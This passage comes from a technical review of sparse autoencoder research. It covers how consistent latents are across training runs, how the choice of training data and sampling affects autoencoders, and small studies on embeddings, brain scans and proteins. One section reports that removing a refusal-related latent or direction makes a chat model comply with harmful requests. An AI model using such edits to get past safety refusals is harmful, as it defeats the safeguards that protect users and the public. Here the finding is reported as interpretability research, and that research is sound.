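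The orphans that Paulo and Belrose could interpret are consistent with the idea that a training run can miss features. If country names in court citations are a real feature of Pythia-160M, the second run did not learn a latent for it. The increase in overlap with longer training is also consistent with this idea, since a dictionary that is still improving should keep gaining features it had missed.

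The nine-seed experiment is evidence against the idea that every run finds a random part of one fixed list of features. If that were true, the fraction of latents unique to one run should approach zero as the number of runs grows. Paulo and Belrose found that a curve levelling off above zero fitted their results significantly better than one falling to zero. But nine runs is a small number to extrapolate from, and a very long list of rarely learned features would produce similar results.

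Gerasimov and colleagues offer the most detailed evidence for interchangeable latents. They first tested how much stable and unstable latents matter by setting groups of each to zero. Unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers zeroed four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than makes up for the difference in firing rate. Zeroing the stable latents still did far more damage to both explained variance and the language model's predictions.

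The unstable latents also had simpler descriptions. Many responded to word fragments, such as "Tro" at the start of a word. "Substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable group's descriptions and 32% of the stable group's. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy.

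The researchers then compared the directions of the unstable latents as a group. The individual directions didn't recur across runs, but the main dimensions they occupied in one run also captured most of the spread of the unstable directions in another. The researchers reproduced this pattern in artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was fairly consistent across runs.

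This evidence is weaker than it may seem. The unstable directions on GPT-2 have an effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions they spread over) of 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. Any random 500-dimensional subspace would capture about 65% of the spread of unrelated directions, so some agreement between runs would occur by chance. The plane in the artificial data also contained 20 real features, which the autoencoders missed. The researchers could partly recover these features by clustering what the autoencoder had failed to explain. Their example therefore involves missed features as well as interchangeable latents, and they say it doesn't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

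Rarity doesn't explain much of the instability either. Lim and colleagues tried to predict which latents would be stable from measurements on a single run. When they used firing frequency to pick the stable latent from a pair with one stable and one unstable, they were right only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They excluded latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, so the test doesn't cover the rarest. The best single predictor, at 82%, was how close a latent's decoder direction was to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents with closer neighbours were more stable.

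The researchers were surprised to find matched latents in crowded regions, because a crowded region should offer many interchangeable directions. They checked whether these matches were accidental by comparing when the latents fired. Matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, and the second-best matches at most 0.03. So the stable latents do recur, but this result provides little evidence about the unstable ones, which Gerasimov and colleagues consider interchangeable.

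Stability does at least distinguish trained language models from random ones, which interpretability scores often fail to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a randomly initialised GPT-2, many latents still had high-scoring descriptions, but the fraction of stable latents fell sharply.

### Methods that make runs agree

The simplest way to make a larger share of latents stable is to let fewer be active at a time. In Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK autoencoders, lowering k from 80 to 32 raised the stable share from 50% to 62% but reduced explained variance from 0.902 to 0.862.

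Their pooling method largely avoids this drawback. They collect the latents of several runs, remove near-duplicates, and build a new dictionary from the 16,384 latents that reappear most often. After brief tuning on about 2 million tokens, explained variance was close to that of an ordinary autoencoder. The interpretability score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, while the two measures based on removing latents fell slightly. During tuning, some of the chosen latents moved towards less reproducible directions, which suggests these directions help reconstruction. The added stability requires more compute because the method needs several full training runs.

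Brzozowski and Chung, in *Aligned Training* (2026), change the autoencoder instead. For every latent i, they require the encoder direction e and the decoder direction d to have an inner product of exactly one. They do this by training a free vector a and computing the encoder direction from it:

e_i = a_i + ((1 − a_i · d_i) / ‖d_i‖²) d_i

Multiplying both sides by d_i shows that e_i · d_i is always 1. On Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 latents and 50 million tokens, two TopK runs trained this way had more similar decoder directions throughout training than two standard runs. Reconstruction was also better, and almost no latents died. Having fewer dead latents may explain part of the gain in similarity, because latents that never learn stay near their random starting directions, which differ between runs and lower the average similarity.

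The stability reported for archetypal autoencoders came from their shared starting point. In this design, each decoder direction is a weighted average of fixed points, usually the centres of clusters in the activations. In the original experiments, every run used the same centres and began with the same decoder. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung repeated this on Pythia-160M and found that the distance between two runs started at zero and stayed there. With random starting weights, the average cosine distance between nearest decoder directions was about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary TopK autoencoders. Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish stability, in which two runs agree at the end, from stabilisation, in which runs that began differently move closer together.

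Cosine similarity can exaggerate agreement when activations have a large mean. On Pythia-160M, subtracting the mean activation reduced the average similarity between cluster centres from 0.36 to almost zero.

In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) trained several autoencoders together, with a penalty when their latents differed. They reasoned that a feature found by two autoencoders is more likely to be real. They tested this on artificial data with 512 known features, using two autoencoders trained without the penalty. The more similar a latent was to its counterpart in the other autoencoder, the more closely it tended to match a true feature, with a correlation of 0.625. But in some runs, about 15 latents in each autoencoder closely matched latents in the other without closely matching any true feature.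 These latents were rarely active.

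## Does it matter which activations are used?

Two training sets with the same number of activations can produce clearly different autoencoders. Ghosh and colleagues changed how they chose activations from a fixed stream of text, and other researchers changed the text itself. The choice of text can matter more than a large difference in quantity. In one experiment, an autoencoder trained on 100 million tokens of instructions captured the direction behind a chatbot's refusals better than one trained on 400 million tokens of general text.

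### Two ways to choose from the same stream

Random sampling keeps every activation with the same probability, whatever its values. A concept present on one activation in 10,000 in the stream is therefore present on about one in 10,000 in the sample. Farthest-point sampling looks for variety instead:

1. Start with one activation from the pool.
2. For each activation not yet chosen, find the distance to the nearest chosen one.
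3. Add the activation for which this distance is largest.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the sample is full.

Suppose a pool has ten activations on a line, eight of them between 1.0 and 1.7 and the other two at 4 and 10. If we start at 1.0 and want a sample of three, the method adds 10 and then 4, so the sample contains both unusual activations. A random sample of three would contain both about 7% of the time.

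Ghosh and colleagues applied each method whenever the buffer refilled, and kept 1%, 5% or 10% of the new activations. Random sampling left the average length (norm) of the activations unchanged. At 5 million activations, farthest-point sampling raised it by 29% on Gemma-2-2B, 34% on Qwen3-8B and 24% on Pythia-160M. At 50 million, the increase on Gemma-2-2B was 19%.

Farthest-point sampling favors long activations because they are far from almost everything. If two activations x and y are perpendicular, the squared straight-line distance between them is ‖x‖² + ‖y‖², which grows with the length of either. Ghosh and colleagues don't name their distance measure, but the shift in length suggests that they used this one. They removed the tokens that mark the beginning of a text and any activation whose norm was more than ten times the reference norm. Otherwise farthest-point sampling would probably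 have picked those first.

### Random against farthest-point sampling

Farthest-point sampling gave a higher automated interpretability score in 79% of the matched comparisons across all models, types and budgets, but it made reconstruction worse. The table gives the average differences on Gemma-2-2B, with p-values in brackets. A positive difference means farthest-point sampling scored higher.

| Measure | ReLU, 5 million | ReLU, 50 million | BatchTopK, 5 million | BatchTopK, 50 million |
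|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | −0.020 (<0.001) | −0.007 (0.001) | −0.023 (0.002) | −0.005 (0.010) |
| Automated interpretability | +0.006 (0.014) | +0.010 (0.023) | +0.026 (0.143) | +0.025 (0.007) |
| One minus absorption | −0.011 (0.242) | −0.054 (<0.001) | −0.010 (0.169) | −0.126 (0.049) |
| Sparse probing | −0.016 (0.027) | −0.019 (0.007) | −0.013 (0.108) | −0.017 (0.346) |
| Spurious correlation removal | −0.064 (<0.001) | −0.037 (<0.001) | −0.090 (0.004) | −0.084 (0.084) |
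| RAVEL | −0.012 (0.053) | −0.010 (0.215) | −0.029 (0.006) | −0.003 (0.642) |

Farthest-point sampling makes reconstruction much worse. The BatchTopK autoencoders trained on 5 million activations failed to recover an average of 1.7% of the loss with random sampling and 4.1% with farthest-point sampling. Farthest-point sampling needed about ten times as many activations to match random sampling, leaving 1.6% unrecovered with 50 million. This makes sense because the evaluation uses ordinary text, which a random sample represents better.

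The autoencoders trained on farthest-point samples also had fewer active latents in the evaluation. With 16,384 latents, k = 80 and 5 million activations, the BatchTopK autoencoder had an L0 of 50.9, compared with 79.8 for random sampling. This is probably because BatchTopK estimates a threshold during training and keeps it fixed afterwards. Long activations would push this threshold up, so fewer latents would reach it on ordinary text.

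The lower L0 doesn't fully explain the worse reconstruction. With k = 160 and 5 million activations, the farthest-point autoencoder of the same width had an L0 of 102 and recovered 96.4% of the loss, while the random one with k = 80 had an L0 of 80 and recovered 97.9%.

For BatchTopK, though, the lower L0 may explain most of the gain in interpretability. Autoencoders with 16,384 latents trained on 25 million random activations scored 0.779 at an L0 of 161 and 0.833 at an L0 of 81. Interpolating between these scores, with L0 on a logarithmic scale, gives 0.809 at an L0 of 110. The farthest-point autoencoder with that L0 scored 0.815, and by Chanin's estimate a difference of 0.006 is well within the noise of a single evaluation. The same calculation for other widths and budgets gives similarly small gaps, except in one case, where the farthest-point autoencoder scored 0.023 below the interpolated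 value.

For Matryoshka autoencoders, by contrast, farthest-point sampling raised the average interpretability score on Gemma-2-2B by 0.039, while halving the target L0 under random sampling raised it by only about 0.009. So the sampling method seems to make their latents easier to describe, but Ghosh and colleagues didn't test whether those latents represent rarer concepts. Unusually long activations don't necessarily contain rare concepts, which can also occur in activations of ordinary length.

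### General text against chat

Choosing text in which a concept is common is a more direct way to get more examples of it. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two ReLU autoencoders on activations from the middle layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. One used the Pile, a large general text collection, and the other used LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Both had 32,768 latents and trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings. The researchers also wrapped the Pile texts in the model's chat format, so both datasets contained its control tokens.

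| Training text | Test text | L0 | Explained variance | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 0.812 | 0.390 |
| Pile | Chat | 75 | 0.754 | 0.502 |
| Chat | Pile | 71 | 0.742 | 0.616 |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 0.808 | 0.280 |

Each autoencoder did better, and used fewer active latents, on the kind of text it was trained on. Training on the other kind of text increased the damage to the model's predictions by 29% on chat and by 120% on the Pile. Cutting the training data a hundredfold increased the damage on Gemma-2-2B by 40% to 100%. This comparison is rough because the models and sparsity levels differ, and the chat and Pile test used only 20 sequences (about 41,000 tokens).

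The differences were clearer in reconstructing the "refusal direction", which Arditi and colleagues had earlier found in chat models. This direction is the average activation at the end of harmful instructions minus the average at the end of harmless ones, and removing it makes a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Kissane and colleagues computed it from 64 pairs of instructions and tested how many latents each autoencoder needed to reconstruct it. They ranked the latents by how much their average activity differed between the two kinds of instruction, then fitted a weighted sum of the top k latents' decoder directions to the refusal direction. A single latent from the chat-trained autoencoder gave a smaller error than 32 latents from the Pile-trained one.

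The top chat latent was active on the control tokens at the end of harmful requests. The top Pile latent was also active on control tokens, but often at the end of the assistant's answer, and another important Pile latent was active on newlines in texts about chemistry. The researchers then tested the model on 100 harmful instructions with one latent's direction removed. Removing the chat latent most similar to the refusal direction bypassed refusals more often than removing its Pile counterpart, and slightly more often than removing the refusal direction itself.

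Using activations from the chat model mattered less than using chat text. Kissane and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the base model's activations for chat text. It reconstructed the refusal direction better than the autoencoder trained on the chat model's activations for the Pile. The 100-million-token autoencoder mentioned at the start, which used only the instructions from the chat data, also beat the Pile autoencoder on many of the other tests, with a quarter of the tokens.

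These results come from one small model and one autoencoder per dataset, and the refusal task favours chat data by design. They still show that the number of tokens alone doesn't predict whether an autoencoder will have a useful latent for a given concept.

### Whole conversations against fixed blocks

How the trainer cuts the text can matter too. Trainers usually join documents end to end and cut the result into blocks of equal length. A token near the start of one document can then attend to the end of an unrelated one, which changes its activation. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Block*, compared this with their method, FAST, which runs the model on each conversation separately. They tested seven instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, using 40.96 million tokens for every method.

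On Llama-3.2-3B, 21.1% of the features learned with FAST were rated high quality, compared with 7.0% and 10.2% for two block-trained baselines, one using the Pile and the other using the same conversations as FAST. Since the baselines differed by only 3.2 percentage points, keeping conversations separate seems to have mattered more than replacing the Pile with conversations.

Li and colleagues explain the improvement with a signal-to-noise ratio for the training gradient: the squared length of the average gradient, divided by the gradient's variance. They treat the effect of the unrelated document as random noise with an average of about zero, which adds variance without changing the average gradient. Joining documents then lowers the ratio from

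‖μ‖² / σ²_signal  to  ‖μ‖² / (σ²_signal + σ²_noise)

They measured 0.50 for FAST and 0.26 for block training. If their assumptions hold, the noise variance is about 92% of the clean gradient's variance.

But the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct whatever activation it receives, so an unrelated document changes the target as well as the input. This looks more like training on a different kind of activation from the ones researchers later want to study than like adding noise. That would also fit Kissane and colleagues' results.

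One reported improvement is so large that it may have another cause. The logarithm of the reconstruction error was 0.65 with FAST and 5.20 with the baseline, so the baseline's error was about 95 times larger if the logarithm is natural. In many language models, the first token of a sequence has a much longer activation vector than the rest, and a few such vectors can dominate the mean squared error. Most conversations are shorter than a 2,048-token block, so the autoencoders trained with FAST were probably trained on more of these first tokens and became better at reconstructing them.

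All the methods also got little training, and the block-trained autoencoders might catch up with more. For smaller models, the narrower of the two dictionary sizes was 8 times the length of the model's activation vectors. At that size, a Llama-3.2-3B autoencoder has 24,576 latents and gets about 1,700 presentations per latent.

### One domain or one oversampled topic

An autoencoder trained on a single domain can use all its latents for that domain. *Resurrecting the Salmon* reports that autoencoders trained on 195,000 clinical questions and answers (the 49 million tokens mentioned earlier) explained up to 20% more variance than ones trained on general text and recovered more of the model's loss. Their reconstruction error was also harder to predict linearly from the activation, which suggests that they missed fewer simple directions. The paper's explanation is that an autoencoder of fixed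 size trained on general text uses its latents for common, generic patterns.

Training on a specialised dataset makes the latents more likely to represent what a researcher in that field wants to study. But Koriagin and colleagues' results for mathematics and Python showed that a specialised domain doesn't necessarily need less data for good reconstruction.

Another option is to keep the general text and add more examples of one topic. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a search for features specific to biological weapons in Claude 3 Sonnet. Even the autoencoder with 34 million latents had few of them. The most relevant features responded more broadly to resources for making dangerous or illegal items, such as bombs and recreational drugs. After the team added synthetic texts about biological weapons to the training data, the most important feature for predicting harmful biology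 prompts responded to discussions of modifying pathogens, and another responded to the dispersal of viral particles.

The team presented this as a preliminary result and didn't report how much text they added or the size of the new autoencoder, so readers can't work out how much oversampling was necessary. Anthropic later built classifiers using features from autoencoders trained with oversampled biology data. When the team took each feature's highest value over a text, these classifiers did about as well on synthetic test sets as classifiers using the model's raw activations, or perhaps slightly better. This shows that the features carry useful information about the topic, although using raw activations doesn't require training an autoencoder.

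### Why there is no single requirement in tokens

Suppose a concept occurs on one activation in 10 million in general text and on one in 100,000 in a specialised collection. These frequencies are invented, but the ratio is plausible for something like the end of a harmful request to a chatbot. With the coverage formula from earlier, and again assuming independent draws, we get:

| Training set | Frequency of the concept | Average occurrences | Chance of absence |
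|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million, general | 1 in 10 million | 0.5 | 61% |
| 500 million, general | 1 in 10 million | 50 | Practically 0 |
| 5 million, specialised | 1 in 100,000 | 50 | Practically 0 |
| 500 million, one tenth specialised | About 1 in 917,000 | 545 | Practically 0 |

Five million specialised activations contain as many examples as 500 million general ones. If learning a good latent takes 337 occurrences, as in the idealised example earlier, it would need about 34 million activations from specialised text or 3.4 billion from general text.

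The specialised set's second advantage is that the concept makes up a larger share of it, so a much smaller dictionary can learn the concept. By the frequency rule that Templeton and colleagues found for Claude 3 Sonnet, the concept needs a dictionary of nearly 10 million live latents for even odds of getting its own latent in general text, but only about 100,000 in the specialised set. Increasing the general set from 500 million to 5 billion activations would provide ten times as many examples, but the concept would be just as rare, so it would still be unlikely to get a latent in a small dictionary. Kissane and colleagues give a similar explanation for the Pile autoencoder's failure, which is that a latent for harmful instructions would rarely be useful on general text.

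The extra examples should come from different texts, since repeating a few documents doesn't vary the other features that occur with the concept.

### What a narrow set leaves out

By the same arithmetic, concepts outside the chosen domain are more likely to be missed. A concept that occurs once in 100,000 activations in general text but once in 10 million in the specialised collection has a 61% chance of being missing from 5 million specialised activations. This may partly explain why the chat-trained autoencoder did more than twice as much damage as the Pile-trained one when tested on the Pile. A mixed set loses far fewer examples, since a set that is one tenth specialised still has about 90% as many examples of each general concept as a general set of the same size.

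A narrow dataset can also hide features that are present throughout it. If every training text is clinical, a feature for "this text is about medicine" is always active, so the autoencoder can add it through its constant term, b_pre, instead of a latent. Features that occur separately in other text but always together in clinical notes can end up in one latent, like the Georgian language and script in the earlier example. If the dictionary is wide compared with the variety of the text, it may also use its spare latents to split common concepts into very specific combinations.

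Narrow data also provides little evidence about when a latent should be inactive. A latent trained only on chatbot requests might activate at the end of any text that mentions a bomb, including a news report, because its training data contained no news reports. A high score on held-out text from the same domain wouldn't rule this out.

These drawbacks are a reason to adapt a general autoencoder to a new domain instead of training one from scratch. Kissane and colleagues suggest fine-tuning it on a smaller amount of specialised text, as McDougall and colleagues later did with conversations for *Gemma Scope 2*. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) proposes boosting, which in machine learning usually means training an additional model on the errors of an existing one. For an autoencoder, this would leave the general latents unchanged and use the specialised text only to learn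 what they fail to reconstruct.

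## What do small studies on images, proteins and text embeddings show?

An autoencoder trained on about a thousand vectors can find features that help explain one narrow skill of a language model. Autoencoders trained on scientific abstracts and brain scans have produced latents that can be used to steer a literature search or correct the outline of a tumour. These results suggest that answering a narrow question takes little data. They are weak evidence about how much data is needed to train an autoencoder for a general language model, because the studies differ in what counts as a sample, how common the concepts are and what counts as success.

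### What counts as one sample

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, studied attention heads (parts of a language model that carry information from one token to another) that turn an item in a series into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". They trained an autoencoder with 512 latents on the output of the first MLP of Pythia-1.4B, which they computed for each token without context, so each token had only one vector. The training set held roughly 1,000 vectors, from 90% of the tokens for the numbers 0 to 500, with and without a leading space, and for number words, days, months and similar series. Training made 100 passes through this set.

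In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) used an OpenAI embedding model to turn each paper's abstract into a single vector of 1,536 numbers. They embedded the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine learning papers, then trained separate TopK autoencoders on the two fields, mostly with 3,072 to 9,216 latents and k between 16 and 64. Each run took about 13,200 steps. If each step used at least 21 abstracts, that is more than one pass over the astrophysics data.

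Studies of embeddings can also be large. Peng and colleagues tested their theory of recoverable features on 90 million texts from 13 datasets, using two embedding models and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on words in context to find the kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. For each of about 80 million words, they combined 768 numbers from Longformer, a model for long documents, with the probabilities that the two compared models gave the word. They scaled up the probabilities to make up 70% of the vector's total magnitude, since the autoencoder might otherwise have ignored them. The autoencoder had 3,000 latents, with an average of 50 active per word.

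For images, a sample is usually one region of a picture. In *Med-SegLens*, Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) trained networks to mark which parts of a brain scan belong to a tumour or an anatomical structure. They trained a separate network and BatchTopK autoencoder for each of four groups: 1,251 scans of adults with glioma (a type of brain tumour), 99 of children with glioma, 60 of patients with glioma in sub-Saharan Africa, and 576 of healthy people. Each autoencoder used k = 32 and had 16 times as many latents as the activations have dimensions, but the paper doesn't state how many activations were used.

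If each scan supplies 150 slices, and the chosen layer divides each slice into 16 × 16 regions with 320 numbers each, the 60 African scans give roughly 2.3 million vectors for 5,120 latents, and the adult scans give roughly 48 million. The third of the four stages in SegFormer-B4, the study's main network, would have these dimensions.

In a protein language model, the unit is the residue, one amino acid in the protein's chain. A protein of 300 residues gives 300 vectors, and each vector depends on the rest of the chain.

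The table compares these studies with the widest sparse autoencoder that Koriagin and colleagues trained on Llama-3.1 8B activations without repeating any. The firing counts cover one pass over the data, and the brain-scan figures are the estimates above.

| Study | One sample | Different vectors | Latents | L0 | Firings per latent, one pass | Quality measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
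| Koriagin and colleagues | Token in context | 1.28 billion, one pass | 128,000 | 32 | 320,000 | Explained variance | 0.720 |
| Gould and colleagues | Token without context | About 1,000, 100 passes | 512 | Depends on the penalty | About 2 × L0 | Effect on the model's next item | Features for a number's last digit |
| O'Neill and colleagues, astrophysics, k = 16 | Abstract | 272,000, 13,200 steps | 3,072 | 16 | 1,400 | Automated descriptions, search results | Latents steer a search |
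| Peng and colleagues, widest | Text | 90 million | 131,072 | 128 | 88,000 | Labels for spelling, places and species | Wide dictionaries find general and specific concepts |
| Tjuatja and Neubig | Word in context | 80 million | 3,000 | 50 | 1.3 million | Difference between two models' probabilities | Short lists of contexts where one model does better |
| Ahmed and colleagues, smallest group | Region of a brain slice | 2.3 million, from 60 scans | 5,120 | 32 | 14,000 | Masks of tumours and anatomy | Edited latents correct some errors |

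### A comparison by firings per latent

By the number of vectors, the run on Llama-3.1 8B is 16 times as large as the one in *BehaviorBox*. Firings per latent reverse the order:

80,000,000 × 50 / 3,000 ≈ 1.3 million

1,280,000,000 × 32 / 128,000 = 320,000

The average latent in *BehaviorBox* fires about four times as often in one pass because the dictionary is so small. By the same measure, the autoencoder for astrophysics abstracts appears to have far too little data, with about 1,400 firings per latent.

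That conclusion would be wrong for many features, because the words come from few documents. Tjuatja and Neubig sampled 1,000 documents across six sources, including web pages, code and Project Gutenberg books. Even if they took 1,000 from each source, the documents average about 13,300 words. The 80 million words are equivalent to only about 120,000 independent ones after the earlier correction for clustered samples, again using an illustrative correlation of 0.05 within a document. The 272,000 abstracts belong to different papers, so they need little correction. For a feature such as a document's topic, the abstracts may provide more than twice as much evidence with about a thousandth of the firings.

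The features that Tjuatja and Neubig list show signs of this clustering. One is the name of a character, "Very Young Man", and another is the word "genus" in descriptions of one group of fish. When they compared the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, four of the five features that favoured the smaller model were about the same recurring note on illustrations in an HTML file. They explain that such duplicates tend to appear when a word occurs in many nearly identical contexts in the corpus and the two models differ greatly on it.

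For other features, such as those about punctuation, the order reverses again. Two commas in the same book can occur in unrelated sentences, so the 80 million words may be worth nearly as much as 80 million independent samples. An embedding of a whole abstract may contain almost no information about a particular comma, so adding more abstracts may not help much.

A document embedding also condenses far more text than a word vector does. If an abstract has 200 words, the astrophysics set represents about 54 million words, compared with 80 million in *BehaviorBox*. But the autoencoder receives only one embedding per abstract and has to represent it with 16 active latents, which favours topics over details.

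For brain scans, the number of patients matters more than the number of image regions, because neighbouring regions often show the same tissue and neighbouring slices the same tumour. If the correlation within a scan is 0.05, the estimated 2.3 million vectors from 60 scans are equivalent to about 1,200 independent ones. More slices from the same people would increase the number of times each latent fires but add no new tumours.

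Residues of one protein share a chain, and even vectors from different proteins may not be independent, because proteins with a common ancestor can have nearly the same sequence. The number of protein families would be a better guide to variety than the number of residues or proteins.

The average number of firings per latent also doesn't show how many latents never fire. In a trial on 8 million words, Tjuatja and Neubig varied how much of the vector's magnitude came from the two probabilities. When they raised that share from 70% to 90%, the proportion of latents that never fired rose from 4.5% to 60.5%. The average was the same in both cases because the number of words, the dictionary size and k were the same.

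### Why a thousand vectors can be enough

Gould and colleagues needed so few vectors because the features they found are very common in their data. One feature responds to numbers that end in 7, another to numbers that end in 8, and so on. Each final digit occurs in about a tenth of the number tokens, or roughly 100 of them. In ordinary text, where most tokens aren't numbers, these features would be much rarer.

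Their training set also contains most of the tokens it is meant to represent, because there are only about 1,000 tokens for the numbers up to 500 and each has one vector without context. The training set of a general autoencoder cannot come close to this coverage, because a token has a different vector in every context.

Even so, the data was barely enough. Gould and colleagues report that without enough data, the autoencoder fails to generalise to the held-out 10% of tokens. They wanted fewer numbers and a larger share of days, months and other series, but balancing the dataset would have made it too small. So they relied only on the features the autoencoder learned for numbers, and tested separately whether those features applied to other series. They don't say at what dataset size training failed, so the result gives no exact minimum.

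A single run was also noisy. The latent whose removal most reduced the probability of the correct next number was the same, on average, for only 58.5% of the tokens with a given last digit. The features were therefore averaged over 100 training runs, which is practical only because each run is so small. Repeated passes over the same data don't solve this problem because they add no new tokens.

Independent tests support the averaged features. A supervised classifier for the last digit learned directions whose average cosine similarity to these features was 0.71. The classifier was trained only on numbers written in digits, but it correctly classified 94 of 102 tokens from other series.

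Gould and colleagues also edited the vectors. Subtracting the feature for 5 from "fifth" and adding the one for 7 should produce something like "seventh", so that the successor head predicts "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, these edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. When it was smaller, they often failed, because the head is biased towards larger numbers in a way the features don't capture. The features were also no use for days and letters.

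Scientific abstracts lie between this case and general text. In the narrowest astrophysics autoencoder, the average latent is active on one abstract in 192. In the idealised calculation used earlier, a good latent needed 337 occurrences when 80 features were active at once. It needs only 64 when 16 are active, so a topic would have to appear in about one abstract in 4,250 to get a good latent. This estimate is surely optimistic, because the researchers chose k = 16 and an abstract can have more than 16 properties.

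O'Neill and colleagues found no dead latents in any of their autoencoders. The error fell smoothly as the number of latents, n, increased, in proportion to n^(−0.12) to n^(−0.18) depending on k. These exponents are close to the −0.163 in Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4 at k = 32, although that formula also includes an error term that doesn't shrink as n grows. The similarity is a good sign, but the abstracts experiment covers only a 4.5-fold range of n, and the error doesn't depend much on rare topics.

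O'Neill and colleagues call their datasets relatively small and expect general text embeddings to need at least two to three times as many latents. Results from Peng and colleagues suggest a much larger increase. Using 90 million texts, they tested whether single latents could identify places, biological species and the first letters of a text, each at several levels of detail. Average accuracy was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. Even the smaller of these is about seven times the 9,216 latents in the largest of O'Neill and colleagues' three main autoencoders.

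Part of that gain came from a higher k, the number of latents active at once, which Peng and colleagues raised from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew. A latent for texts that begin with "a" became less accurate at medium widths, as more specific latents activated on some of those texts instead, and improved again at large widths. This dip in accuracy disappeared when the smaller dictionaries had the same k as the largest.

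### Checks from outside the autoencoder

Small studies can often test a latent against something other than a language model's description of it. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, designed their method around such a test. Suppose a publisher has thousands of headlines and the number of clicks each one received:

1. They train an autoencoder on embeddings of the headlines.
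2. They select the latents that best predict the number of clicks.
3. A language model describes each selected latent, for example as "mentions being surprised or shocked".

Each description becomes a hypothesis about what attracts clicks, and testing it on new headlines can disprove it. A follow-up, *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026), changes the second step to account for other variables that could explain the outcome.

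On synthetic datasets, the method recovered the known answers with an F1 score at least 0.06 higher than any alternative's. Movva and colleagues also used it to look for differences between the parties' speeches in the US Congress and for drivers of engagement with online headlines. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue from such results that autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. Their evidence includes a comparison in which the hypotheses did better than ones based directly on the embeddings, without an autoencoder.

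This kind of success requires only a few latents that predict the outcome and have accurate descriptions. The other latents in the dictionary can be duplicates or make no sense. A concept that predicts clicks across many headlines is also probably common, so the latents this method uses are likely to need little data to learn.

The outside checks on the abstracts were weaker. O'Neill and colleagues mainly used automated interpretability scores, with six test abstracts per latent. The median correlation between the automated judge's confidence and the truth was 0.85 to 0.98 for astrophysics and 0.65 to 0.71 for machine learning. This gap can't be attributed to the larger number of astrophysics abstracts, because their topics may also be easier to tell apart. They suggest comparing the latents with an existing thesaurus of astronomy terms, which would be a more independent test.

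They did test whether the latents were useful for search. For 50 real queries in each field, they switched off one latent that was active on the query and switched on another. A language model then tried to identify from the search results which concepts had changed. At the same similarity to the original query (a cosine of 0.75), editing latents was about 20% more accurate than having a language model rewrite the query. They tested only latents whose descriptions scored above 0.9, so the result may not apply to the rest.

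*BehaviorBox* selects latents by an outside measure that overlaps with the autoencoder's input. Tjuatja and Neubig kept only latents whose most activating words had clearly different probabilities under the two models. But those probabilities made up most of each input vector's magnitude, and the words came from the training data, so some latents were bound to group words by this difference. A test on new documents would show whether the same contexts still favour the same model.

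The brain-scan study has the most detailed labels. Its masks show where each type of tissue is, so Ahmed and colleagues could calculate how much of a latent's activity fell inside each tissue type. They also changed latents and measured the effect with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their sizes.

The largest improvement was for edema, the swelling around a tumour. The network trained on adults marked too much of it in children's scans. Lowering the edema latents raised the edema Dice score from 39.4% to 74.2%, compared with 60.0% for a standard clean-up that removes small disconnected regions. For a network trained on children and tested on adults, the same method raised the edema score only from 45.2% to 49.3%, and the average over all tissue types fell slightly. The researchers tried many edit strengths and judged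 them against the true masks. They acknowledge that a hospital wouldn't have those masks and suggest choosing the strength by signals such as the network's uncertainty.

The procedure also found latents for facial parts and accessories in 30,000 photographs of faces, with separate eye latents for people with and without glasses. The dataset has labeled masks for both eyes and glasses, but none that would match a latent for something like a particular kind of lighting.

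Protein annotations also let researchers score a latent without asking a language model to describe it, because biologists have marked known binding sites and other functional regions in public databases. If the test proteins contain 100 residues in zinc-binding sites, and a latent is active on 80 residues, 60 of them in those sites, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. But if a latent matches no annotation, researchers again can't tell from the database whether it represents noise or something biologists haven't described.

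### Do the features reappear in other data?

If autoencoders trained on a small dataset find real features of a model, at least the common features should reappear when the data changes. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on different collections of text. They compared pairs of collections, including one pair that separated Wikipedia-based datasets from other datasets and one that was split at random. Between 26% and 59% of decoder directions had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, shared at most 15% of its directions between collections, and typically about 1%. Latents that were active more often in both collections were more likely to match.

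Common features also reappeared in wider dictionaries. About 70% of the decoder directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072. This is encouraging for small studies, which often use dictionaries of about this size. But even the small dictionaries in this experiment were trained on tens of millions of texts, so the result doesn't show that a few hundred thousand would give the same features.

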